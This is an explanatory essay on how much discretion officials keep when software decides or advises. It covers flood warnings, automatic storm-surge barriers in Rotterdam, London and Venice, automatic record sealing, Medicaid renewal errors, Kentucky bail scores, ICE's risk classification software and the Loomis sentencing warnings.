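Officials in Kerr County said they had been reluctant in 2025 to "cry wolf" by ordering evacuations. Their worry has some basis, because dangerous weather is so rare that even good warnings are often wrong. One National Weather Service office says a little over a third of its flash flood warnings are false alarms. Nationally, about three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms. Both figures may be too high, because floods and tornadoes in unpopulated areas can go unreported.

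It is less clear whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more casualties in places with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. Residents also had little idea what that rate was. The first study measures deaths, which matter more than reported behaviour, but other differences between places could explain part of its result. The second relies on what people say they do. Neither studied floods, so they offer weak support for withholding a flood warning to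 protect the credibility of the next one.

A stronger reason to involve local officials is that the right action depends on the place. Most flood deaths in the United States occur in vehicles, so a message that sends a whole valley onto the roads at 3 a.m. could kill people who would have been safe upstairs. A local fire chief may know which crossing floods first and which campsite has only one way out. Local officials can also repeat a warning that hasn't worked. In Comfort in 2026, firefighters sounded the sirens a second time because some residents were lingering.

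Automatic sending avoids delays when officials are asleep or ill, or when a dispatcher is on another call. After the 2025 flood, some Texas legislators showed interest in alerts that go out as the river rises. A private company, River Sentry, has since installed 104 sirens along the Guadalupe that rising water sets off directly, much as it triggers some storm-surge barriers. In Kerr County, an automatic message triggered when the river reached flood stage at Hunt would have gone out at about 3 a.m., two hours before the CodeRED message.

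Such a system is only as good as its sensors and threshold. A siren at Hunt would not have helped the camps upstream. In Valencia, a threshold of 200 cubic metres a second would have triggered phone alerts at noon, for a surge that had subsided by four o'clock. Some people would have stayed at home, and others might have dismissed a second alert that evening.

Automatic warnings and evacuation orders can follow different rules. An automatic message to get away from the water on foot or go upstairs is a minor inconvenience if it proves unnecessary, so it can have a low threshold. An order to evacuate by road can do harm if it is wrong, which is a good reason to leave it to someone who knows the roads. That person still needs a deputy to take over when they don't answer the phone.

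## Software that acts without an official

When software acts on its own, people take part only beforehand, by writing the condition that triggers the act, or afterwards, by correcting the result. The private sirens on the Guadalupe work this way.

Storm-surge barriers show what an agency gains and loses by leaving officials out of a decision. Rotterdam, London and Venice face much the same choice about when to close a normally open barrier against exceptionally high water. A computer decides in Rotterdam, a duty controller decides in London, and in Venice in 2020 two senior officials decided by following a set procedure.

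| Barrier | Closing rule | Who decides | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maeslant (Rotterdam) | Forecast of more than 3.0 m at Rotterdam or 2.9 m at Dordrecht | Computer | An operational team at the barrier |
| Thames (London) | No single level; a matrix of tide, surge and river flow | Duty controller | The controller has the final say |
| MOSE (Venice), in 2020 | Forecast of at least 130 cm | Two officials | The same officials, until six hours before the high water |

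The Dutch heights are measured from a national zero close to average sea level, and the Venetian ones from a local average, so the figures are not comparable.

### The Maeslant barrier

The Maeslant barrier has two hollow gates, each 210 metres wide, which rest in docks on either side of the shipping channel to Rotterdam. To close the channel, the control system fills the docks with water, floats the gates out to the middle, and lets water into them until they sink to the bottom. Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues report in *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods* that the system, known by its Dutch initials BOS, bases its decisions on weather forecasts, measured water levels and flood simulations. Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the barrier, gives the closing rule on its page *Maeslant Barrier* and says that in principle no human intervention is required.

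The builders automated the decision to close the barrier because they thought people were too unreliable. *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999) puts the human failure rate at one in a thousand for complex tasks such as deciding when to close the barrier and then closing it. The software had to be at least ten times more reliable, failing to close the barrier less than once in 10,000 times.

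The limit for failing to reopen was stricter still, at less than once in 100,000. When the barrier is shut, water from the Rhine collects behind it. If it rises higher than the water on the sea side, the pressure could destroy the gates, which are built to resist the sea. Chaudron and colleagues also estimated that closing without good reason would cost shipping millions of guilders. A cautious official therefore could not simply close the barrier whenever in doubt.

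The designers also made sure that an unanswered message could not hold up a closure. Before BOS starts to fill the docks, it sends a message to the harbour control centre. If no confirmation arrives within a time limit, BOS issues a warning and carries on. When Goorden and colleagues rebuilt part of the decision rules as a mathematical model, they first assumed that BOS had to wait for confirmation, but experts on the system corrected them. Kerr County had no such fallback when the forecasters' calls went unanswered.

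### The closure of December 2023

The barrier first closed automatically at its normal threshold on 21 December 2023, during Storm Pia, 26 years after it was built. Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues (2024), in *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, the official report on the storm, give the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 a.m. | BOS pages the operational team |
| About 3 a.m. | The team is in place; BOS expects to close at 8:10 p.m. |
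| 12:10 p.m. | The port receives an advance warning |
| 4:30 p.m. | The port receives a request to stop shipping, with two hours to do it |
| 6:30 p.m. | Signals at the barrier turn red |
| 8:10 p.m. | The gates float out |
| About 9:30 p.m. | Both gates are on the bottom |
| About 2 a.m. | The river side is higher than the sea side |
| About 4 a.m. | The gates are afloat again |
| About 5 a.m. | Shipping resumes |

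The gates moved at the minute BOS had forecast 17 hours earlier. The water peaked at 2.44 metres at Rotterdam and at 3.13 metres at Hook of Holland, on the sea side of the gates.

At 10 that morning, the national water centre forecast 3.00 metres at Rotterdam if the barrier stayed open, and the rule requires a forecast of more than 3 metres for a closure. BOS makes its own calculation, which evidently exceeded the limit. Under the rule, a forecast a centimetre over the limit has the same result as one a metre over. An official with discretion might reasonably have waited for another forecast or asked the port what a closure would cost just before Christmas.

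The operational team could still have intervened. Zijderveld and colleagues describe its task as supervising the closure and stepping in if BOS fails or seems about to make a wrong decision, neither of which happened. This discretion is narrower than deciding whether to close, since the team is supposed to judge whether the software is working, not whether the storm is bad enough. These judgements are hard to separate when the forecast is 3.00 metres, because someone who thinks closure is unnecessary may conclude that the software has made a mistake.

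Earlier closures show another way people can take part. *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, by Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, says that until 2023 the barrier had closed only for tests or because its managers intervened. Yet *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007), a report in the trade magazine H2O, attributes the first storm closure to a computer, with almost 20 specialists standing by. Both can be right if the managers brought about the closure and the computer then carried it out.

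### Why the Dutch brought people back

The case for automating the barrier rested on reliability estimates that proved far too optimistic, according to *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance*, a doctoral thesis funded by Rijkswaterstaat (Mooyaart, 2025). The original contract allowed the whole barrier, including its machinery, to fail once in every 1,000 attempts to close, and the contractor chose a completely automatic procedure to meet that target. In 2003, consultants repeated the analysis and put the failure rate at about one in every ten attempts.

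The gap had two main causes. The designers had made one estimate for all software failures. The consultants estimated a failure rate for each software task, and even the lowest of these rates was higher than the designers' total. The designers had also assumed that a first-rate safety organisation would maintain the barrier, but Rijkswaterstaat had not set one up.

Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could not achieve one in 1,000 and relaxed the requirement to one in 100, after a study found that the change would mean raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes. To meet the new requirement, it reorganised maintenance around the parts most likely to cause a failure and officially made repairs by staff during a closure part of the system. If a valve sticks or a program crashes, staff now have set procedures for fixing it while the storm approaches.

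An analysis from 2005 that left out these repairs put the failure rate at four in 100 closures. The final estimate, which Rijkswaterstaat accepted, was one in 100. If repairs accounted for the whole difference, staff would have to prevent about three out of every four failures. Other changes to the barrier and to the analysis probably account for some of the difference.

Nobody can check these estimates against experience, because one automatic closure in 26 years provides almost no evidence about a failure rate of one in 100. The estimates come from a model with more than 1,200 pages of diagrams showing how small faults could combine. Mooyaart considers the model difficult or even impossible to update. Managers still struggle to meet the relaxed requirement.

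The comparison with human error was also less favourable to software than it seemed. The one-in-a-thousand figure covered only mistakes by people, but people would have operated the same valves and pumps, which can fail whoever gives the order. Vrancken, Van den Berg and Dos Santos Soares (2008), in *Human factors in system reliability*, concluded from the barrier's history that humans cannot be excluded from operating such systems or from making the decisions.

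### The Thames Barrier

London has no equivalent of the 3-metre rule. According to the Environment Agency's *The Thames Barrier*, the decision to close the barrier depends on the height of the tide, the accompanying surge, and the flow of the river into the tidal Thames. A tide that is safe when the river flow is low can cause a flood when the flow is high. The duty controller makes the decision, guided by a mathematical matrix that combines the three factors.

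A person may have the final say at the Thames Barrier because controllers there get regular practice. The need to weigh three quantities doesn't explain it, since software could apply a matrix too. The barrier closed 221 times for flood defence between 1982 and November 2025, about five times a year, and staff also operate it every month for tests and maintenance. Controllers can learn from that many closures, and their managers can see whether they decide well. A controller at the Maeslant barrier could face only one such decision in a whole career.

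The Thames closures also serve two purposes. Controllers closed the gates 119 times to keep out the tide and 102 times because high tides had combined with a full river, which threatens western districts such as Richmond and Twickenham. Shutting out the tide leaves room for the river water, but only until the sea falls and the gates can open again.

The 200th closure, on 21 October 2021, was of the first kind. Low pressure and northerly winds coincided with spring tides, the highest of the monthly cycle. The Environment Agency reported in *Thames Barrier closed for 200th time* that the gates began to move at about 10:45 a.m. for a high tide at about 2:30 p.m., and that the closure reduced the risk of flooding for up to 640,000 properties. The barrier normally closes about four hours before the peak, and the agency can forecast dangerous conditions up to 36 hours ahead. The controller therefore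 has time to consult forecasters, unlike the officials in Kerr County.

### Venice, December 2020

MOSE is a set of gates that lie on the seabed at the entrances to the Venetian lagoon and rise to keep out high tides. It first protected the city in October 2020, while still in a trial phase. ANSA's *Mose definite regole emergenza con 130 cm si alzano le barriere* reports that the emergency procedure allowed the barriers to go up from a level of 130 cm. Elisabetta Spitz, the government's special commissioner, and Cinzia Zincone, the head of public works in the region, decided whether to raise them. They could follow the forecast until six hours before high water, after which the procedure could not be changed.

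On 8 December the forecast tide was 125 cm, so the barriers stayed down. The tide reached 138 cm and flooded about half the city (CNN, 2020). By the time the authorities realised the forecast was wrong, it was too late to raise the barriers, according to ANSA's *MOSE raised after miscalculation led to Venice floods* (2020).

The mayor, Luigi Brugnaro, wanted the city to decide and called for a shorter chain of command. Water News Europe's *Venice flooded again due to failing procedure* (2020) also blamed the procedure, which it said required a decision 48 hours ahead, partly because of shipping. Zincone gave a figure of six hours. The 48 hours may refer to the first notice to ships, and the six hours to the last chance to change the decision.

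A shorter chain or a computer following the same rule would also have left the gates down, because the forecast was 125 cm and the threshold was 130 cm. The threshold was at fault because it made no allowance for a forecast that was 13 cm too low. Mooyaart explains that storm-surge barriers normally close at a level well below the one that would cause a disaster, because forecasts can be wrong. In Venice, almost half the city is already under water at 130 cm.

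An official with discretion can allow for forecast error case by case. Claudio Vernier, who owns a bar on St Mark's Square, told CNN that the authorities should have raised the barriers as a precaution because no forecast is perfect. They raised them the following night for a tide that reached only 123 cm, either because they had become more cautious or because the forecast was too high this time.

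As a lasting remedy, a steering group led by the prefect, the national government's representative in Venice, later decided to lower the threshold to 120 cm and then, within two years, to 110, ANSA reported. The gates would have gone up on 8 December under a threshold of 120. But a lower threshold can still fail if the forecast is too low. Eos' *For Venice's Floodgates to Work, Better Forecasts Are Needed* gives the example of a forecast of 105 cm, which would leave the gates down, followed by a tide of 115.

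It also means more closures. The 2025–26 season had a record 38, according to Distretto Veneziano Ricerca's *Febbraio 2026* (2026), though the weather that winter was very unusual. Beggiora's *Mose attivato a Venezia alle 6.30* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 MOSE held back a tide of 117 cm, keeping the lagoon at 91 cm and St Mark's Square dry. Under the 2020 rule, the gates would have stayed down for a tide of that height. Closures harm both shipping and the lagoon. A University of Padua study found that they reduce the sediment reaching the salt marshes by 32%, according to Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Il Mose salva Venezia ma distrugge la laguna* (2026). Shopkeepers who want the gates up at every doubtful forecast don't suffer these harms, so someone has to weigh them, either once when setting the threshold or before each tide.

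### Sealing criminal records

Most barriers close a few times a year, while software that seals criminal records may decide thousands of cases in a night. Sealing hides a record from most employers and landlords, though police and courts can usually still see it. In most American states, people used to have to petition a court to seal a record, and a judge decided each request.

J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr, in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020), studied Michigan when people had to petition a court to have their convictions set aside. They found that only 6.5% of eligible people had done so successfully within five years of becoming eligible. Many did not know they could apply, and the forms, the fees or the prospect of going back to court deterred others. Judges had discretion over the petitions they received, but the procedure had already excluded most of the people the law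 was meant to help.

Pennsylvania passed the first automatic sealing law in 2018. Each month the state's court administration searches its records for cases that meet the conditions, such as an old minor conviction with no serious offence since. It sends the list to the state police, who compare it with their own records and have 30 days to point out cases that don't qualify. The county courts then issue orders to seal the rest, but no judge considers whether a particular person deserves it. In its first year or so, the process sealed records for more than a million people. Michigan's automatic system followed in April 2023, and state officials expected it to clear at least one conviction for more than a million people.

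Automation on this scale makes the law's eligibility conditions matter more than any judge's attitude. Pennsylvania's law at first excluded people who owed court fines or costs. A judge hearing a petition might have asked whether the person could afford to pay, but a database search showed only the unpaid balance. In 2020 the legislature dropped the condition for fines and costs but kept it for restitution owed to victims.

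Wrongly cleared convictions are also harder to notice than missed ones. If a court clerk never recorded how a case from 1994 ended, the software can't determine that it qualifies, and the person may not learn that it is still visible until after losing a job offer. Someone whose conviction is wrongly cleared has no reason to complain. Michigan's law requires the court to reinstate a conviction that the automatic process should not have set aside, but somebody has to discover the error first.

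### The Medicaid renewal fault

In Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, a fault in software that acts without an official can spread before anyone notices it. States have to check regularly whether members still qualify. Under federal rules, they must first try to renew coverage automatically, using data they already hold, such as wage records. If the data show that a person qualifies, coverage continues without the person having to do anything. Otherwise the state sends a form, and people who don't return it can lose coverage.

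During the pandemic, states had to keep almost everyone enrolled in Medicaid. They resumed eligibility checks in spring 2023, with tens of millions of people to review. Some of their systems tested the household as a whole, although the rules required a separate test for each person. The difference matters because children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents.

Suppose a mother's wages have risen above the income limit for adults but are still well below the limit for her two children. A correct system renews the children and sends the mother a form. A faulty one, unable to renew the whole household, sends a form covering all three. If the form goes to an old address, the children lose their insurance even though the state already had proof that they qualified.

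In September 2023 the federal government announced that 29 states and the District of Columbia had the fault, and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would get their coverage back. The states had to reinstate those they had wrongly removed, correct their software, and stop removing people in the affected households for unreturned forms until they had fixed the problem. Some could do the checks by hand in the meantime.

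A caseworker can make the same mistake, but it affects only that caseworker's cases, and a colleague may apply the rule correctly. Here the software gave every family in the same position the same wrong result. One correction to a state's program fixed all its later renewals, but it couldn't undo the months in which a child had gone without treatment.

### When software may approve but not refuse

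Under the Medicaid rules, software can renew someone's coverage with no further questions, but the state must ask for information before it can end coverage. This is one-sided automation, in which software may complete a decision in the person's favour but an unfavourable decision requires another step.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began testing a version of this in January 2026. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to a short list of treatments the government considers prone to overuse, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Doctors can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before payment. Private companies use AI to help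 examine the requests. A licensed clinician must make any decision against payment, but approvals don't need a clinician.

Letting software approve requests and leaving the rest to clinicians suits cases where a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval. A needless knee operation wastes public money and carries some risk, but a patient refused a necessary one stays in pain and may not know how to appeal. The arrangement also lets clinicians spend their time on the doubtful requests. If software approves 700 out of 1,000 requests, clinicians read only the other 300.

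The clinician who reviews those 300 requests knows, however, that the software has declined to approve each of them, and may start by assuming that something is wrong. The companies also receive a share of the money that their reviews save, so they gain when their clinicians refuse requests. Requiring a human to make every refusal protects patients only if that person has time to read the file and no reason to prefer one answer.

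One-sided automation also depends on one answer being clearly safer. That is usually the case for a benefit renewal, but not for the Maeslant barrier, where closing can cause a flood from the river and staying open can cause one from the sea.

### Handing over control in stages

An agency can also begin with a person in charge and withdraw them as evidence accumulates. Suppose a state lets an AI system issue prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, and plans to loosen a physician's oversight in three stages:

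| Patients | What the physician does | Can the physician stop a prescription? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | Yes |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | No, but can correct it |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Only corrects those in the sample |

In the first stage, the AI only recommends, since nothing happens until the physician agrees. From the 101st patient on, it acts without waiting for that agreement, so a patient may already have used the cream when the physician finds a mistake. The state could limit the damage by letting the AI choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

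Checking the prescriptions of 100 patients is enough to find a common fault but not a rare one. If 3% of prescriptions were seriously wrong, the first 100 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no such error. After 500 patients without one, the same reasoning would rule out an error rate much above 0.6%. Both figures assume that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that the physician notices every error. But a physician who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may read the next ten less carefully.

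Staged release therefore works best for decisions that are frequent, similar and easy to correct. Acne prescriptions meet all three conditions, and Medicaid renewals could have met them too. A state that had checked a few hundred households by hand before switching on its software would probably have found a family whose children qualified but whose mother didn't. The Maeslant barrier has closed automatically only once in 26 years, which is too rare for staged release to work well.

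## Predictions, recommendations and removed options

An agency can change how officials use their discretion without changing an algorithm's form or arithmetic. A bail judge who is told only "moderate risk" has a prediction and must decide what to do. If the judge is told "moderate risk, no money bail recommended", the prediction is the same, but someone else has already said what to do. If that recommendation is later removed, a judge who wants to release the defendant has to justify the decision alone. The law may allow the same decisions in all three situations.

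Agencies often introduce a score and the advice based on it together, which makes it hard to tell which one changes decisions. Kentucky, however, had its bail score for about five years before it added advice.

### Kentucky's bail score

After the police book someone into a Kentucky jail, an officer from the state's pretrial service interviews the defendant and phones a judge within 24 hours. The defendant isn't on the call, and the judge takes only a few minutes to decide whether to require money for release. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025) describes a 2018 case in which the judge set bail at $7,500. The defendant couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial.

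From March 2011 to June 2013, the officer used 12 yes-or-no questions to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, gives the points:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Verified local address, and in the area for the past 12 months? | 0 | 2 |
| Verified means of support? | 0 | 1 |
| Current charge a Class A, B or C felony? | 1 | 0 |
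| New charge while another case is pending? | 7 | 0 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier failure to appear for a felony or misdemeanour? | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier failure to appear for a criminal traffic violation? | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanour convictions? | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier felony convictions? | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier convictions for violent crime? | 1 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse? | 2 | 0 |
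| Earlier conviction for felony escape? | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony? | 1 | 0 |

A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer told the judge the label but not the total.

Suppose a defendant has another case pending (7 points), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no verified address (2). The total is 13, so the judge hears "moderate". A second defendant has the same record but has also lost a job and has no other support, which brings the total to 14, so the judge hears "high". The judge can't tell that these two are only a point apart, or that a third defendant, also "moderate", has only 6 points.

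The officer counted an address as verified only if at least five people reached through the defendant's phone confirmed it. If five friends of the second defendant had answered and confirmed the address, the total would have been 12 and the label "moderate".

### Advice on top of the same score

In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. It gave no advice on high scores and did not change how scores were calculated. Judges now received a recommendation for a defendant with 13 points but not for one with 14. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

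The recommendations were far more lenient than judges' existing practice. About 90% of cases scored low or moderate, which led to a recommendation of no money bail, but judges had set no money bail in only 31% of those cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching existing practice would have recommended no money bail only for scores below 4. The same scores could have been used with either cut-off, so the legislature's choice of 14 was a policy decision and not the result of better prediction.

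Albright used more than 130,000 bail decisions to measure the law's effect in two ways. Albright excluded cases that the law diverted from arrest to a citation, because their absence from the jails could have looked like a change in judges' behaviour.

The simpler method compares the change among low- and moderate-risk cases with the change among high-risk cases, which got no advice. The share of decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points more among low- and moderate-risk cases, an increase of roughly 50% from a starting point of 31%.

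The other method looks only at cases near the cut-offs. It measures how much more often judges set no money bail just below a cut-off than just above it, before and after the law:

| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

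Before the law, judges already treated defendants with 13 points more leniently than those with 14, partly because of the label and partly because those with 14 more often had a felony conviction. Both differences remained after the law, so subtracting the earlier gap removes their effect. The remaining 6.2 percentage points are an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with 14 points who got no money bail.

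The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk label, a discussion that had been optional. If some judges heard the label for the first time in June 2011, part of the 6.2 points came from the label instead of the advice.

The lower cut-off helps to separate the two, because defendants on both sides of it got the same advice. The gap there can only reflect the label. Before the law, that gap was 7.9 points, 80% of its later size, which suggests that judges were already using the label in about 80% of cases. At the upper cut-off, the label's full effect can't have been more than 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8), so greater use of the label after the law would have added at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. The advice therefore accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%.

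The lower figure is uncertain because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the 2.0-point change at the lower cut-off was not statistically significant. If judges had used the label in only half of cases, the same calculation would be consistent with an effect of about zero.

Albright also ran a check that doesn't depend on the 80%, looking at defendants who were charged with a misdemeanour and had no points. A judge can see without a label that someone with a minor charge and no record is low risk. Yet judges also set no money bail more often for this group after the law, by about 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 66%.

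### Did the advice inform judges or protect them?

Albright's explanation is that advice protects judges from blame. In Albright's model, a judge compares two expected costs:

Cost of no money bail = chance of misconduct × blame if it happens

Cost of money bail = chance of detention × cost of detaining someone

Suppose, using invented figures, that a judge sees a 20% chance of misconduct and rates the blame for it at 10. Setting no money bail then has an expected penalty of 2. Money bail brings a 60% chance that the defendant stays in jail, which the judge rates at 3, so its expected penalty is 1.8 and the judge requires it. If the legislature's advice reduces the blame to 8, the expected penalty for setting no money bail falls to 1.6. The judge now chooses that option, although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed. As Albright told McKay, after the law "some of the blame for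 a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

The advice followed mechanically from the label, so a judge who already knew the label learned nothing more from the advice about who was risky. This counts against the rival account, in which the advice worked by giving judges information about the defendant. That account also can't easily explain the change for misdemeanour defendants with no points.

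Judges may still have learned from the law what "moderate" meant. The label isn't a percentage, and a judge who had taken it to mean a 40% chance of misconduct might have inferred from the law that the real figure was lower. Some judges may have respected the legislature's wishes, and others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Albright's data rule out the simplest version of learning, but they don't measure the effect of blame. The direct evidence that blame matters is anecdotal. For example, some New York judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

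Kentucky's result is also larger than most. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In Dane County, the Public Safety Assessment's printout barely changed the rate of cash bail, but the judge's decisions already matched about 70% of the recommendations without the printout, so the advice couldn't change much. In Kentucky, the advice contradicted what judges usually did, and even then they required money bail in about half of the cases where the law advised against it.

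### How immigration officers lost "release"

An agency can also remove a recommendation. Since 2012, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports noncitizens, has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment. It rates a person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high, and recommends what to do. An ICE officer then accepts or overrides the recommendation, subject to a supervisor's review.

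The list of possible recommendations has shrunk twice, according to an analysis of ICE data that NYCLU (2020), a civil liberties group in New York, filed in court:

| Period | What the software could recommend |
|---|---|
| Until about February 2015 | Detain, release, set a bond, or leave it to a supervisor |
| From then until June 2017 | Detain, release, or leave it to a supervisor |
| After June 2017 | Detain, or leave it to a supervisor |

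The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said it had removed "release" to align the process with an executive order on border security, according to Defense One (2018). Officers could still release people, and an ICE spokesman quoted in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* said that officers always make the final decision. He also said the software could still give advice on bond, which doesn't fit NYCLU's reading of the data.

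*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions before and after 5 June 2017, the day of the change. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. After the change, the software recommended detention in more than 90% of cases, and officers followed that recommendation almost as often as before. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against it.

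Before June 2017, officers overrode the software's recommendations to release people well over half the time, but almost never overrode its recommendations to detain. A release recommendation therefore didn't guarantee that a person would go free, but an officer who wanted to release someone could cite it. After that date, the officer had to contradict the software and then persuade a supervisor.

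Removing "release" may not have caused the whole fall, because ICE changed two other things on the same day. It altered the scoring of flight risk, and it made the software refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. Someone whom a supervisor would have released under the old version might have stayed in custody because the new version recommended detention instead of referring the case, even if "release" had remained on the list. Hausman says the data can't separate the effects of the new scores from those of the new recommendations. Albright's study is stronger on this point, since Kentucky's scoring stayed the same.

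The working paper *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) found that officers had already begun to reject advice to release people in February 2017, just after President Trump took office, and that the software change in June formalised what they were doing. If so, the software can't explain the whole decline in releases that year. But a gradual change in officers' attitudes wouldn't produce a sudden drop on 5 June, so the software change may also have reduced releases.

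ICE officers also differ from judges in having supervisors who can overrule them and affect their careers, so they may have taken the option's removal as an order not to choose it. Evans and Koulish (2020), the first researchers to obtain the algorithm, argue in *Manipulating Risk* that political preferences drove its recommendations, although ICE presented them as measures of risk. Hausman suggests that agencies should make such policy changes as openly as any others.

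Later auditors wanted more explanation from officers who departed from the software's recommendations. HSToday reported that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754 (3%) of the 339,478 people the software had recommended detaining. The auditors checked a sample of 266 of these releases and found too little justification in 190. Their report, *ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used*, recommended a formal policy on how officers should document their reasons, especially when they deviate from the software's recommendation. Better records would help anyone reviewing a release, but when the software advises detention, they would also make releasing someone more work than detaining them.

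### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

Courts have tried to protect discretion by adding words to the display. The leading American case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee from a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent.

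The judge sentencing Loomis received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that compares an offender's record and interview answers with data on other people. COMPAS shows the risk of reoffending as three bars on a scale of one to ten, and Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

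Loomis argued that this was unfair because the company kept its formula secret, the scores described groups instead of individuals, and the program took gender into account. The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that contains the scores has to list these limits and warn the judge that:

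- the company has refused to disclose how the program weighs its factors
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies question whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- it compares people with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin
- its makers designed it for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

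The limits are hard to apply consistently. The court allows judges to use a low score when diverting someone from prison, but not to use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison. Two offenders might both be bound for prison and differ only in their scores. If the judge diverts the offender with the low score, the other goes to prison because of a high score.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried about the wording. She wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS along with other factors but may not "rely" on it. An appeal court can check whether a judge listed other reasons, but not how much the score contributed to them. In Loomis's case the Supreme Court accepted the judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, which may well be true but which nobody can verify.

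### An experiment on the warnings

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans who were not judges but had jury experience. The participants decided whether to grant bail in 50 past cases. The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years.

The warnings changed participants' estimates of the chance of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants who read the warnings were also no better at identifying the defendants who did reoffend. Little changed when the language was simpler or when participants were told how inaccurate the predictions were.

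The warnings also had no effect on decisions in a version of the study where participants saw the machine's prediction without deciding on bail first. The researchers ran this version because someone who has already decided may stick to that decision, whatever a warning says.

Only a much stronger treatment had a clear effect, and it was harmful. *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* reports that participants who received feedback, a reward for correct answers and striking graphical warnings followed the advice less often, and departed from it more when it was closer to the truth. A general warning can make people more suspicious of a machine, but it doesn't show them which predictions are wrong.

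The experiment gives no support to the court's expectation that the warnings would help judges give the scores the right weight. But it doesn't show that the warnings are useless in Wisconsin's courts. The participants decided on bail, not sentences, and no defendant's freedom depended on their decisions. In Wisconsin, a judge must also give reasons other than the scores for a sentence, and a defence lawyer can quote the warnings in argument.

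### Evidence and uncertainty in place of advice

Some designers explain the algorithm's advice instead of warning about it. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, showed eight sitting state judges how the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation would change if one fact about a defendant were different, such as one fewer conviction. This could have shown a judge that a recommendation depended on a single fact. At first the judges thought the changes had happened. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because their job was to judge the actual defendant, and none of their decisions changed. Eight judges is a small sample, but their reactions were consistent.

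Leaving out the recommendation may have a larger effect. For *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) recruited 320 people in the UK through an online research site and analysed the results of 290. In each puzzle, participants judged whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some worked alone. Others got a yes-or-no recommendation, with or without further information, from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The last group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation.

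All the groups were about equally accurate, but they made different kinds of mistake. Those who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this with a standard formula:

Threshold = −½ × [Z(share of real themes found) + Z(share of false themes accepted)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and a lower threshold means the person says yes more readily. A plain recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19. With a shift of that size, someone who finds 60% of real themes and accepts 20% of false ones would find about 67% and accept about 26%. Adding an explanation to the recommendation lowered the threshold further, by 0.34. People who saw only the evidence had about the same threshold as those who worked alone.

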